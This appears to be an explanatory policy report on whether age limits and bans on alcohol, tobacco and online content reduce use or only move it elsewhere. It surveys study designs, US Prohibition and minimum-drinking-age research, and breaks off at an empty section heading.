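# Restricting minors' access to a product: does use fall, or does it move out of sight? Evidence from alcohol, tobacco, drugs, online content and AI

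## How to tell a fall in use from a shift

Rules to keep minors away from alcohol and tobacco are old, but similar rules for the internet are recent. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that require adult websites to check that visitors are at least 18 (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026, *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*). Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Some companies that run AI chatbots now set age limits too. All of these are access restrictions, meaning rules that stop some or all people from getting a product, in full or in part.

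A single access restriction can end some use and move some out of sight, whether among different people or for the same person on different days. The question is therefore how much of the earlier use ended and how much moved, and answering it takes clear terms and careful measurement.

### What a rule forbids, and whom it binds

Under a prohibition, anyone who wants the product has to make it or find an illegal seller, whereas an age limit leaves legal supply to adults in place, so a minor can get the product from an adult. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) compares methods of age assurance, or finding out a user's age, from a declared birth date to a face scan or identity document. None of them stops an adult from setting up a device or account as their own and then letting a child use it. An age limit also stops applying to each person who reaches the set age, so some of the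 people it holds back will start later.

Rules also differ in whom they bind. The Australian law places its duty on the platforms, and neither children who keep an account nor their parents face a penalty, according to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first follow-up survey by the country's online safety regulator. Drinking-age laws can reach further. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2011) discusses an American campaign group that wants 18- to 20-year-olds to be free to "purchase, possess and consume" alcohol, three acts that a law can forbid separately. A child loses little by trying to get round a rule that binds only the seller. Binding the child as well adds a deterrent, but probably also a reason to hide use, including from researchers who run surveys.

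A company may restrict access more than the law requires. The US laws on adult websites set age limits, and some sites responded by checking ages. Pornhub, the largest, instead blocked all visitors, including adults, from most of the states concerned, as Brown and colleagues describe. Two of its biggest competitors carried on without checking ages.

### Where the earlier use goes

In an invented town, under-16s watch 100 hours of online video a week, 60 on one large site and 40 on smaller ones. A new law sets an age limit of 16. The large site blocks everyone it believes to be younger, and the smaller sites ignore the law. The large site's own figures for under-16s fall from 60 hours to zero. Total use, meaning all the video under-16s watch from any source, falls by 15 hours.

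| Part of the earlier use | What the teenagers do | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched access | Go on watching the smaller sites, which never applied the limit | 40 |
| Evasion | Still watch the large site, with a false birth date, a parent's account or a VPN | 25 |
| Supplier switching | Move from the large site to the smaller ones | 20 |
| Product substitution | Play online games instead | 5 |
| Postponement | Stop, and come back at 16 | 6 |
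| Stopping | Give up online video for good | 4 |

(A VPN, or virtual private network, is a service that makes an internet user appear to be in another place.)

Displacement is the sum of evasion, supplier switching and product substitution, which comes to 50 hours in this town. Untouched access is separate because that use never moved, but it matters just as much to the total. From the start, 40 of the 100 hours were beyond the law's reach, however well the large site applied it.

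The site can truthfully report that it has ended under-age viewing on its recorded accounts, even though 85% of the viewing continues. The net reduction is the fall that remains after counting everything that moved. It is 15 hours if the concern is video, but 10 if the concern is all screen time, because games then count too. If the aim is adults who watch less, only the last 4 hours count. Any figure for how much use fell therefore needs to specify which use and by when.

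Gaps this wide occur in real data. In the browsing records that Brown and colleagues analysed, time on Pornhub fell by 54% after the US laws, while time on all adult websites fell by 8%.

Postponement is the hardest outcome to detect. During the law's first year, the 6 hours and the 4 hours look the same because the teenager has stopped watching in both cases. Researchers can tell them apart only by following the same people past their sixteenth birthday. Whether postponement counts as a success depends on the purpose of the rule, and it would for legislators who think that 13 is too young and 16 is old enough.

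### Use, harm and visibility

Legislators usually restrict a product because of some harm, but researchers usually measure use because they can count it. Harm doesn't always fall when use does. Suppose an hour on the large site causes one unit of harm, an hour on a smaller site causes *h* units, and games cause none. The law takes 35 hours off the large site (25 of the 60 remain because of evasion) and adds 20 hours to the smaller ones. Total harm changes by 20*h* − 35 units, so it falls only if *h* is below 1.75. If the smaller sites are twice as harmful per hour, harm rises by 5 units even though use falls by 15 hours.

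Some researchers suspect that *h* is large in practice. Zeve Sanderson of New York University, who worked on a study of the US age-check laws, wrote that the laws appear to drive users towards "potentially less regulated & more dangerous alternatives", as Reason reported. The study used data on internet searches and did not measure harm, so the remark is a conjecture. Harm could also fall by more than use, for instance if the use that stops is the use after midnight. Brown and colleagues measured minutes of viewing in detail but state that they have nothing to offer on welfare.

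Whether use is visible is a separate question, and any answer has to name who can or can't see it, such as a parent, the provider, a regulator or a researcher, because the same change can hide use from one and reveal it to another. When a 14-year-old watches on a father's account, the site records an adult, while the father may know more than he did before. In the invented town, 25 hours of under-age viewing still take place on the large site, but the site no longer recognises them as under-age, so any protection it keeps for young users no longer applies. Parents can lose sight of use too. In Australia, eSafety found that parents' awareness of their children's social media use fell after the under-16 rules began.

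A shift can look like a fall when researchers can't see the use that has moved. Many sources of web data locate visitors by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, so a Texan who switches on a VPN drops out of the Texas figures as if they had stopped visiting. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by using a commercial panel of about 550,000 devices, each with a fixed home location, so visits through a VPN still counted in the right state. The panel does not record private browsing windows, however, and it includes no devices that belong to minors.

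Surveys have a different weakness because people tend to underreport their drinking. *Bayesian modelling of population trends in alcohol consumption*, a study of South Africa, describes the usual correction, which is to scale the answers up until they match records of production, sales and trade. But sales records do not show who drank the alcohol, so the estimated share drunk by 15-year-olds still depends on what people tell interviewers. A new rule might also make children less willing to admit use, which would lower reported use even if actual use stayed the same.

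### Building a comparison

We can assume that the law removed 15 hours of use in an invented town, but in a real town researchers can't observe the same teenagers both with and without the law. They have to estimate what would have happened without it, mostly in one of four ways. None of these methods corrects a bad measure, so if researchers applied them to the large site's own figures, all four could show a fall of 60 hours with high statistical confidence.

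The simplest design compares the same group before and after a restriction. eSafety surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 in November and December 2025, shortly before the Australian rules took effect, and surveyed the same children again in March and April 2026. Using the same children removes the risk that differences between two samples explain the change. But without a comparison group, the design cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of anything else that happened in between. The children were several months older by the second survey, and older children tend to use more social media, which would mask part of any effect. The first survey also came at the end of the Australian school year and the second during term. Use may have started falling before the first survey, because eSafety had been writing to technology companies since August and a national publicity campaign had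 begun on 19 October.

The wider study, eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, will follow more than 4,000 children and their families for over two years. It adds phone tracking for those who agree to it, and linked education and health records. Tracking should reduce errors caused by faulty memory and reluctance to admit use. It cannot provide the missing comparison with places that don't have the rule, because the rule applies throughout Australia.

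Difference-in-differences adds places that have no rule. Suppose that weekly viewing in the invented town fell from 100 hours to 80, and that in a similar town across the state border, with no law, it fell from 90 to 85. Five hours would probably have gone anyway, which leaves 15 for the law. Feng, Ganguli and colleagues (2024), in *Difference-in-Differences for Health Policy and Practice*, set out what this reasoning needs:

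- The two places would have followed parallel trends without the rule.
- Nobody changed behaviour in anticipation of it.
- The rule had no effect in the comparison place.

No test can confirm that the trends would have been parallel, because nobody observes the first town without its law. Researchers usually check whether the two places moved together beforehand, but with noisy data that check can easily miss a real divergence. The estimate also depends somewhat on whether the towns are assumed to share a trend in hours or in percentages. With a shared percentage trend, the second town's fall of 5.6% implies that the first would have reached 94.4 hours, and the estimated effect of the law shrinks to 14.4 hours.

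The condition about the comparison place is especially doubtful in this field because displacement violates it. If only one of two equal-sized states has raised its age limit for tobacco, a teenager who crosses the border to buy a pack of cigarettes lowers sales at home by one pack and raises them next door by one pack. Difference-in-differences on the sales records then gives a fall of two packs, although nobody has smoked any less.

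Another problem is that laws often take effect at different times in different places. Older versions of the method could use early adopters as the comparison for late ones, which Feng and colleagues warn can even reverse the sign of the result when effects change over time. Brown and colleagues avoided this by comparing each state separately, over 25 weeks, with states where Pornhub had not yet blocked access. Each comparison ends about eight weeks after the block, which is long enough to detect people turning to VPNs but much too short to detect postponement.

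Regression discontinuity compares people just below an age limit with people just above it. Americans one month short of 21 and those one month past it are nearly alike, except in what the law lets them drink. If drinking jumps at 21, the limit was holding it down just before, provided that nothing else affecting drinking changes abruptly at that age. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use*, which uses toxicology tests of fatally injured drivers aged 16 to 25, considers leaving education and starting full-time work or family life as other explanations, but argues that they are unlikely to produce so sharp a jump. The result also depends on the lines researchers fit to the data on either side of 21, because fitting straight lines to a curved trend can create a false jump or hide a real one.

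Even a clean jump shows only how the limit affects people about to reach the legal age. Many of them have friends old enough to buy for them, and 15-year-olds may respond quite differently. If those friends do buy for them, the jump understates what the limit would achieve without such help. A jump at 21 also does not show whether the people held back by the law drank less over their lives or only started later. The design cannot be used to study a prohibition, because there is no birthday to compare across.

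Synthetic control suits a single state or country that has no obvious close match. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) defines a synthetic control as a weighted average of untreated places, with weights chosen so that the average resembles the place with the rule in the years before the rule began. If teenagers in one state watched 100 hours, an equal mix of states at 120 and 80 would match that figure, though a credible match must also hold over several years and for other characteristics. The estimated effect is the difference between the place and its synthetic control after the rule begins. Abadie's standard example is California's tobacco control programme, adopted in 1988. The method is most valuable over longer periods, when events unrelated to the rule also affect a place's figures.

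Synthetic control fails when no mixture of untreated places matches the treated one. For example, no average of other states can match the state with the highest teenage smoking rate, a limit the Tax Policy Center lists among the method's conditions. Border shopping undermines the method as much as it does difference-in-differences, and *Bayesian Spatial Synthetic Control*, a tutorial that reworks the California case, treats the flow of cigarettes between states as a reason to doubt the standard estimate. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) applied synthetic control to the US age-check laws using Google search data. These data don't measure visits, and Google publishes only relative figures, so one cannot subtract a percentage fall in searches for one site from a percentage rise for another. For a rule that covers a whole country, as Australia's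 does, the untreated places have to be other countries with comparable surveys, and fewer remain each time another government adopts the rule.

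## Banning a product for everyone: alcohol in the United States, 1920 to 1933

The United States prohibited alcohol for adults and minors from January 1920 to December 1933. *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work*, a Boston University opinion article, reports that drinking rebounded quickly in the 1920s but reached only about two-thirds of its pre-Prohibition level. Whether that figure is right, and how much of the fall the ban caused, is still in dispute. People still cite Prohibition as proof that bans fail, and the article's title makes a similar claim.

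### What the law banned

The Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution banned the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of "intoxicating" drinks. It did not ban drinking. The Volstead Act, which Congress passed to enforce the amendment, counted any drink with at least 0.5% alcohol as intoxicating, so the ban covered beer as well as whiskey. The act also banned possession, except in a person's own home for the household and its guests. Wine for religious use and liquor for medical use stayed legal.

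This left drinkers considerable room to switch suppliers. Households could drink what they had stored before the ban, or buy concentrate from grape growers to dilute and ferment at home. Still, *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a 2006 essay by the historian J. S. Blocker reprinted by Skeptic, describes a collapse of commercial supply. About 1,300 American breweries made full-strength beer in 1916 and none did a decade later, while the number of legal retailers fell by 90%. Enforcement against the illegal sellers who replaced them was limited. In 1927 only 18 of the 48 states budgeted any money for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prohibition's real lessons for drug policy* (2011).

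Restrictions on alcohol also began before 1920. By 1918, 31 states had passed their own prohibitions, though just over half the population still lived in states without one. The federal government closed the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918, and a wartime ban on sales began in July 1919. Because alcohol was already restricted in 1919, that year is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of national Prohibition.

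### Estimating how much people drank

No direct figures exist for alcohol consumption during Prohibition, because official figures were based on taxed production and illegal sellers didn't report theirs. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) uses four indirect measures: deaths from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), deaths from alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. The paper estimates how each measure varied with drinking in years with data on both, then uses that relationship to estimate drinking during the ban. It finds that consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level at the start, then rose to 60–70% within several years.

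Alcohol damages the liver whatever its source, so these proxies capture total use, including liquor from bootleggers and home stills. But some of them also depend on how harmful each drink was. If illegal liquor was more poisonous, deaths from alcoholism would rise even if consumption stayed steady, and part of the apparent recovery in drinking after 1921 would not be real.

A harder problem is to separate the ban's effect from everything else that happened around 1920. The death rate from cirrhosis was lower during Prohibition, but most of the fall came before the national ban. The rate had been falling since 1908, fell faster from about 1916, had almost reached its low point by 1919, and stopped falling in 1920, when the ban began. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, started from the comparison that most earlier writers had relied on. Cirrhosis killed 7.3 Americans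 per 100,000 a year during Prohibition, against an average of 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997. Several writers had credited the ban with a cut of almost 50%.

Dills and Miron modelled each state's cirrhosis death rate from its rate the year before, along with national income, alcohol taxes and the age and sex mix of the population. They used the British cirrhosis rate as a stand-in for the temperance mood shared by several countries, and allowed separately for 1917–1919. They then simulated the same years without the national ban and concluded that the ban had cut cirrhosis deaths by 10–20%. The result depends on the choice of model, and estimates from individual versions ranged from a 31% reduction to a 21% increase.

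That estimate covers only the national ban. If wartime restrictions caused the steep fall of 1917–1919, restricting alcohol had a considerably larger effect than 10–20%. Dills and Miron doubt that the restrictions caused it, because Congress gave no money to enforce them and because the war, the 1918 influenza and falling immigration all changed the population at risk. They say they can't rule it out.

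In the same paper they estimate that a 1% change in drinking goes with a 0.4–0.7% change in cirrhosis deaths. At face value, their 10–20% fall in cirrhosis deaths therefore implies that drinking fell by between a seventh and nearly a half. Miron and Zwiebel's estimate for the later 1920s, a fall of 30–40%, lies within that range, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

Arrest figures are less favourable to Prohibition for the later years. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, by Dills, Jacobson and Miron, uses police figures on drunkenness arrests from up to 599 cities. Two campaign groups, one for Prohibition and one against, collected the figures separately, and the two sets mostly agree. Arrests were 20–30% lower in 1920–1922 than the paper's model would predict without Prohibition, but there was no measurable difference in 1923–1925. Arrests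 respond to drinking faster than cirrhosis does, but they also depend on policing. If officers became stricter about drunkenness once alcohol was illegal, the figures would understate any fall in drinking. The series ends in 1925, eight years before repeal.

*Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) reports that when sales records resumed after repeal, legal alcohol consumption per head was only 37% of its 1910 peak in 1934 and still only 58% in 1939. Some of the gap must be due to the Great Depression, and some probably to bootleg liquor that the official figures missed. But cigarette consumption, which no ban affected, fell by only about 15% between 1929 and 1933, so poverty alone is unlikely to account for the gap. Americans did not drink more than in 1910 until the 1970s, which Blocker takes as a sign that Prohibition changed habits for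 decades.

Miron, one of the same economists, produced the least favourable estimate. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), he concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. He suggested that demand may hardly respond to price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive as forbidden fruit, or that illegal alcohol may not have cost much more than legal alcohol had. He found some support for the last explanation. Bootleggers paid no alcohol tax and ignored regulations, which would have offset part of the cost of working illegally.

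Economists disagree about the earlier state bans too. Dills and Miron found almost no effect on cirrhosis, and the steepest declines came in states that had stayed wet, such as New York and Pennsylvania. Many of the state laws were loose. Alabama, for example, let residents import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. In *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, Law and Marks (2020) found that the bans significantly reduced mortality. They corrected for the delay between a law's passage and its enforcement, allowed for counties that were already dry, and counted a wider range of alcohol-related deaths. However, Jacks and colleagues checked the source of Law and Marks's county data for a few states and judged about three-quarters of the entries wrong.

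Most of these estimates are well above zero, but none comes near the 100% reduction that a ban aims for. Even the economist Mark Thornton, a fierce critic of Prohibition, accepts that Americans may have bought 20% less alcohol in 1927–1930 than in 1911–1914. Thornton, who was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects mainly to what they drank instead.

### Stronger drink and poisoned drink

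Thornton's paper relies on the "iron law of prohibition", which holds that the harder the authorities enforce a ban, the stronger the banned product becomes. Richard Cowan, a campaigner for legal cannabis, coined the phrase in 1986. The argument is that an illegal seller's largest expense is avoiding detection, and that this expense grows with the bulk of the goods.

It takes 20 gallons of 5% beer to supply a gallon of pure alcohol, but only 2.5 gallons of 40% whiskey. Suppose that either quantity would cost $10 to supply legally, and that hiding and moving illegal drink adds $1 per gallon of liquid. The beer then costs $30 and the whiskey $12.50, so anyone who mainly wants the alcohol now has a strong reason to choose whiskey.

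Beer prices rose more than spirits prices during Prohibition, as the iron law predicts. Thornton cites figures from Irving Fisher, an economist who supported the ban, in which beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirits prices by 270%. Dills and Miron object that such figures ignore inflation of about 75%, and that the lowest quoted prices for some drinks were below those before the ban. This is a good argument against the claim that alcohol in general became hugely expensive. It weakens the iron law less, because the law requires only a change in relative prices. Inflation affects both drinks alike, and on Fisher's figures the price of beer relative to spirits more than doubled.

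The mix of drinks also changed. Beer consumption collapsed, and spirits made up a growing share of the alcohol people drank, after three-quarters of a century of decline. Thornton says that Americans drank more spirits than before the ban, whereas Blocker says that the volume never regained its earlier level. There are no sales records to settle the question, but both describe a shift from beer to spirits. Thornton accepts that total alcohol consumption fell, even though spirits made up a larger share of it.

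The evidence is weaker for the iron law's claim about enforcement. Prohibition can be used to compare a ban with no ban, but not mild with harsh enforcement of the same ban. Thornton describes the move to spirits as swift, while the federal Prohibition Bureau's budget tripled over the 1920s. The move therefore looks more like a response to the ban itself than to increasingly harsh policing. The concealment argument also applies only to drink that has to be transported. Wine made at home from grape concentrate did not have to be smuggled, and wine's share of American drinking rose.

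Poisoned alcohol was a separate danger with two main sources. Amateur distillers made impure spirits, and bootleggers redistilled industrial alcohol, which the federal government required manufacturers to poison so that nobody would drink it. In the mid-1920s officials tightened the rule to require high levels of methanol, which redistilling can hardly remove. Some of the deaths therefore resulted from how officials chose to enforce the ban rather than from the economics of hiding a product.

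Estimates of deaths from bad liquor range from 1,600 to 11,700 a year. Jacks and colleagues tried to improve on these estimates by comparing cities that allowed alcohol sales again at different times between 1933 and 1936. Where sales resumed, deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6%, or about 3,277 a year. That category includes poisoning but also lightning strikes, so the link to bad liquor is an inference. Ohio records offer some support. Deaths there from "other acute poisonings" fell by 30% between 1931–1933 and 1934–1936, but total deaths in the records also fell by 17%, so repeal can explain only part of the drop.

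*Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2017) estimated 2.4 additional infant deaths per 1,000 births in counties that allowed alcohol sales after 1933. It concluded that repeal probably harmed public health on balance in the short run, even though the drink became safer. So each drink did more harm under the ban, as the iron law's supporters say, but it doesn't follow that total harm rose. This comparison leaves out the violence of the illegal trade. *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (Miron, 1999) found that homicide rates rose with spending on enforcement, and argued that enforcement was a cause.

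### The young

Supporters of Prohibition had their greatest hopes for the next generation. Fisher wanted the country to give up on existing drunkards and keep the young from starting. Cirrhosis deaths and arrests are almost useless for checking whether fewer young people started drinking. Cirrhosis takes years to kill. In 1998 it caused 1.4 deaths per 100,000 Americans aged 25 to 34 and 25.4 per 100,000 among those aged 55 to 64. The arrest figures are totals for whole cities, not broken down by age.

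Thornton points out that the average age of people who died from alcoholism fell by six months between 1916 and 1923, when it should have risen if the young had been spared. But the average would also fall if older drinkers cut down most, or if bad liquor killed people sooner. Blocker describes students who came to see Prohibition as a symbol of a stifling older order, and novels and films that made drinking glamorous, but college students were a conspicuous minority of their age group. Blocker also writes that people were shocked to see women drink in speakeasies, the illegal bars of the period, but many women had always drunk at home, so part of the apparent increase was existing drinking that had become visible.

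The better-measured evidence on children concerns what happened before birth or in early childhood. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The longevity of dry laws* (2025) reports that people born under state or national prohibition lived about two months (0.17 years) longer in old age, and attributes this to less drinking in pregnancy. *The Developmental Effect of State Alcohol Prohibitions at the Turn of the 20th Century* (Evans, Helland and colleagues, 2016) uses state bans to study the later schooling, obesity and height of men who enlisted in the Second World War. These studies concern mothers' drinking, so there is still no reliable answer on whether 16-year-olds drank less under Prohibition.

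### With legal supply to adults

Under an age limit, illegal sellers lose most of their potential customers to legal shops, and the remaining customers have little money, so there is much less revenue to support an illegal trade on the scale of the 1920s. The iron law, which holds that prohibition pushes sellers toward stronger products, should also apply more weakly. A minor who gets beer from an older friend gets a labelled product of ordinary strength, made by a brewer whom regulators can inspect. An age limit also leaves licensing in place. Before 1920, towns used licences and local ordinances to keep bars away from schools, and Thornton notes that Prohibition took those tools away by putting the whole trade outside the law. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition in the United States* concludes from later experience that partial prohibitions can bring substantial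 health benefits at an acceptable social cost, without much enforcement.

An age limit has a corresponding weakness, because adults can pass the product to minors. Many drinkers in the 1920s paid several times the old price, whereas under an age limit a minor who gets alcohol through a willing adult pays the shop price. Before 1920, Virginia's state ban included a rule of this kind, which let most adults import a quart of spirits every thirty days but excluded minors and students. Such a rule does not stop adults from sharing their alcohol with their children.

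After repeal, some counties stayed dry while their neighbours allowed sales, which gives a rough idea of how nearby legal supply can weaken a ban. Jacks and colleagues estimated 2.8 additional infant deaths per 1,000 births in these dry counties, slightly more than in the counties that had legalised alcohol. If drinking in pregnancy explains the increase, residents were crossing the county line to buy alcohol. Teenagers can often get it from adults much closer to home.

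## The legal drinking age: less drinking, or drinking postponed and hidden

After Prohibition ended in 1933, most American states set a minimum age for buying alcohol, usually 21, and few changed it before 1970. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar, 1996) counts 29 states that lowered the age between 1970 and 1975. The voting age had just fallen to 18, and many people thought that anyone old enough to fight in Vietnam was old enough to drink. Researchers soon reported more crashes among teenagers in these states, and some states began to reverse the change in the late 1970s. In 1984 Congress passed a law that threatened to withhold highway money from any state with a limit below 21. South Dakota challenged the law and lost in the Supreme Court in 1987. By 1988 every state had a limit of 21.

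The drinking age went down and then up at different times in different states, while a dozen states kept it at 21 throughout. Researchers can use this history to test whether minors under an age limit keep drinking but hide it, and whether they only put off the drinking, and its harm, until they turn 21.

### Drinking and crashes when the age changed

Wagenaar and Toomey (2002), in *Effects of Minimum Drinking Age Laws*, collected the research published from 1960 to 1999 and found 241 analyses. They rated 135 of these as higher quality because they followed places over time, had a comparison group, and used a probability sample or a full count of the population. The results of those 135 were as follows.

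| Outcome | Analyses | Significantly less with a higher age | Significantly more with a higher age | No clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol consumption | 33 | 11 | 1 | 21 |
| Crashes and drink-driving | 79 | 46 | 0 | 33 |
| Other problems, such as injuries and vandalism | 23 | 8 | 0 | 15 |

If drinking ages made no difference, chance would produce about three significant results in each direction among 135 analyses. The actual counts are 65 in one direction and 1 in the other. Many of the analyses reuse the same states and crash records, so they aren't independent, and journals may have preferred clear results. Even so, it would take a very strong bias to produce this ratio if drinking ages had no effect.

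The best summary of how much the drinking age affects crashes is the Community Preventive Services Task Force's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, a review of 33 studies from the United States, Canada and Australia. Crashes among the affected young drivers fell by a median of 16% where governments raised the age and rose by a median of 10% where they lowered it. Having both results helps a lot, because a long-running decline in drunk driving could explain the fall but not the rise.

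*Raising the alcohol purchase age*, a 1987 study of 26 states, estimated that the change reduced drivers' involvement in fatal night-time crashes by 13%. The US road safety agency also used an average of 13% when it calculated that the drinking age of 21 had prevented 846 deaths in 1997. Official totals of lives saved are calculated from an estimated percentage reduction, so they are no more reliable than that estimate.

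The evidence on drinking is weaker than the evidence on crashes. This must be partly because police records cover every fatal crash, while most figures on teenage drinking depend on what teenagers admit. But the age limit may also have changed how teenagers drank more than how much they drank. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, rates the evidence in Wagenaar and Toomey's review as weak, partly because the review did not assess displacement.

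When Massachusetts raised its drinking age from 18 to 20, researchers compared its 18- and 19-year-olds with those in upstate New York. The Community Guide's *Reducing Alcohol-impaired Driving* records that fatal night-time crashes involving a single vehicle fell by 15% in Massachusetts, and by 31% relative to New York. The same study found no significant change relative to New York in how many teenagers drank or how much they drank, only in how they got their alcohol. If both results are right, fewer teenagers died on the road even though they went on drinking. However, a survey of this kind can easily miss a moderate fall in drinking, so the finding of no change is less certain than the fall in crashes.

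Teenagers in most places had little difficulty finding another supplier. Wagenaar and Toomey report studies in which between 44% and 97% of the shops and bars tested sold alcohol to young-looking buyers without asking for identification. In most surveys, between 5% and 21% of teenagers had used false identification, and well over half said that alcohol was easy to get. Some drove to a neighbouring state with a lower drinking age, which added the risk of driving home drunk.

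It is a little surprising that an age limit so often evaded had any effect. One explanation is that even a small inconvenience deters people who don't care much about drinking. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking* favours another explanation, that the law established a norm and many people obey laws without fear of punishment. Enforcement adds to the effect. When officials send young buyers to check on shops, sales to minors typically fall by at least half.

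### States that chose the limit and states that Congress pushed

In *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, the economists Miron and Tetelbaum began with the standard result that, across all states from 1976 to 2005, a drinking age of 21 was associated with about 8% fewer traffic deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds than a drinking age of 18. They then checked which states this result came from. When they left out the four earliest states to adopt 21 (Michigan, Illinois, Maryland and New Jersey), the estimate fell to 3.5%, which could be chance. For states that adopted it after 1984, the estimate was less than 1%.

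They argue that a state that raises its drinking age on its own probably has residents who are already angry about drunk driving, and perhaps police who are already cracking down on it, so deaths might have fallen there anyway. States that raised the age to keep their highway money are a better test because the pressure came from outside.

They also found that the gains in the early states did not last. Deaths fell by about 17% in the year of the change, but one to two years later the reduction was about 5% and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They suggest that the new limit disrupted 18- to 20-year-olds' usual ways of getting alcohol, but that these young people soon found new ones. That would be supplier switching with a delay of about a year, and researchers who looked only at the first twelve months would mistake the early drop in deaths for a lasting one.

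There are several replies, some better than others:

- The estimate for the late states is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 6%, so it only just includes the figure for the whole country, but it does include it.
- In the states that adopted 21 from 1984 onwards, the model shows deaths about 7% above trend one to two years *before* the change. The new limit can't have caused that, so something else was probably raising deaths in these states and may have hidden a benefit.
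- Limits spill over borders. When a late state raised its age, teenagers from neighbouring states lost a reason to drive there, so deaths may have fallen in the comparison states too.
- The Task Force found stable effects over follow-up periods of seven months to nine years, which is hard to square with a gain that disappears in two. But its search ended in 2000, and many of its studies drew on the early states.

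Miron and Tetelbaum are probably right that figures around 10% overstate what the federal law achieved in reluctant states. Their case for no effect is weaker, and their own results on drinking are some evidence against it. In an annual survey of high school seniors, the share who had drunk recently was almost 4 percentage points higher under a drinking age of 18, and the share who had recently had five or more drinks in a row was about 3 points higher. For recent drinking, the difference was 5 points in the early states and 2.8 in the late ones. The difference in the late states is not statistically significant, but neither is the gap between the early and late states. As Miron and Tetelbaum point out, under-reporting could also explain some of the difference.

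Almost all of these results concern 18- to 20-year-olds, who are legally adults. The crash data do not show the indirect benefit expected for younger teenagers. That benefit was expected because seniors who can buy beer pass it on to 16-year-olds, and a limit of 21 should remove legal buyers from schools. *Behavioral Policies and Teen Traffic Safety* (Dee and Evans, 2001) found at best limited evidence of any effect on deaths at 16 and 17. Miron and Tetelbaum found that higher limits were associated with 7–10% *more* deaths among drivers aged 17 and under. One possible reason they mention is that a 17-year-old may be willing to wait one year to drink legally, but not four, and may therefore give up on obeying the law at all.

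### Either side of the twenty-first birthday

Regression discontinuity studies, which look for a jump at the twenty-first birthday, avoid the argument about early and late states because they use data from after every state had the same limit. *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2007) found that people drink on 21% more days just after turning 21. Deaths from car crashes jump by 14% at that age, suicides by 15%, and alcohol overdoses and other deaths directly due to alcohol by 30%.

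Conversable Economist's *The case against reducing the drinking age* (2011) summarises their later work, in which deaths from internal causes such as disease hardly change at 21. This is a useful check because turning 21 shouldn't affect illness. Injuries also jump at that age. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States* (2017) reports 8.4 extra hospital admissions and 71.3 extra emergency visits per 10,000 person-years, mainly among young men.

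Under-reporting could inflate the jump in drinking, but it can't explain the deaths or the sharp rise at 21 that *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* found in tests of killed drivers.

So the limit does reduce drinking just before 21, despite fake IDs and older friends. Miron and Tetelbaum object that this doesn't settle whether 21 is a better limit than 18, because the same jump in drinking might occur at whatever age people can legally buy alcohol. They seem to be right on that narrow point. In Canada, where the drinking age is 18 or 19 depending on the province, Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman found in *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control* that the limit reduces deaths among young men and cuts what they call "extreme" drinking. The effects were much smaller for women.

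A higher drinking age can save lives even if the jump in deaths moves with it. Suppose that, out of every 100,000 young people, 92 die each year while they are below the drinking age and 100 once they are above it, wherever the limit is set. (The gap of 8 is Carpenter and Dobkin's estimate of the extra deaths per 100,000 person-years if the age fell to 18.) Between the ages of 18 and 21, 300 people would die with a limit of 18, and 276 with a limit of 21. The higher limit would prevent 24 deaths over those three years, although deaths would still jump at 21.

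This saving disappears only if the people who had to wait die at a higher rate than 100 a year after they turn 21. If 24 more of them die in their early twenties, the limit has only postponed the deaths. Comparing deaths just before and just after the 21st birthday can't detect this.

### Beginners at 21

Dee and Evans looked for harm that a higher drinking age might postpone instead of prevent. They reasoned that people learn to combine alcohol and driving safely partly from their own and their friends' experience, so someone who starts drinking at 21 may make a beginner's mistakes at 21 instead of 18.

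The pattern of deaths in 1977 fits this idea. In states with a drinking age of 18, the risk of dying in a car rose until 18 and then fell with every year of age. In states with a drinking age of 21, it rose until 18, dipped, rose again at 21, and then fell.

A stricter test compared people aged 22 to 24, all of whom could drink legally, by the drinking age in their state when they were 18. Those whose state had set it at 19 had 7.5% fewer deaths at 22 and 8.9% fewer at 23 than those whose state had set it at 21, or about 3.9 fewer deaths a year at those two ages in an average state. But a drinking age of 19 also raised deaths at 18 and 19 by 5.2%, or 3.6 a year. On these figures, raising the drinking age from 19 to 21 saved no lives on balance, although the people who died were a few years older.

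The result is disturbing but fragile. Both numbers have wide margins of error, and a net saving or a net loss of several deaths per state would fit the data about equally well. The sum also omits deaths at 20 and 21, on either side of the new limit. The pattern is odd too. People who could drink at 18 had more practice than those who had to wait until 19, so they should have gained more, but their later advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. Dee and Evans suggest that 18-year-olds still had parents watching them, whereas 19-year-olds learned faster on their own. That may be so, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

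### Adults who grew up under different limits

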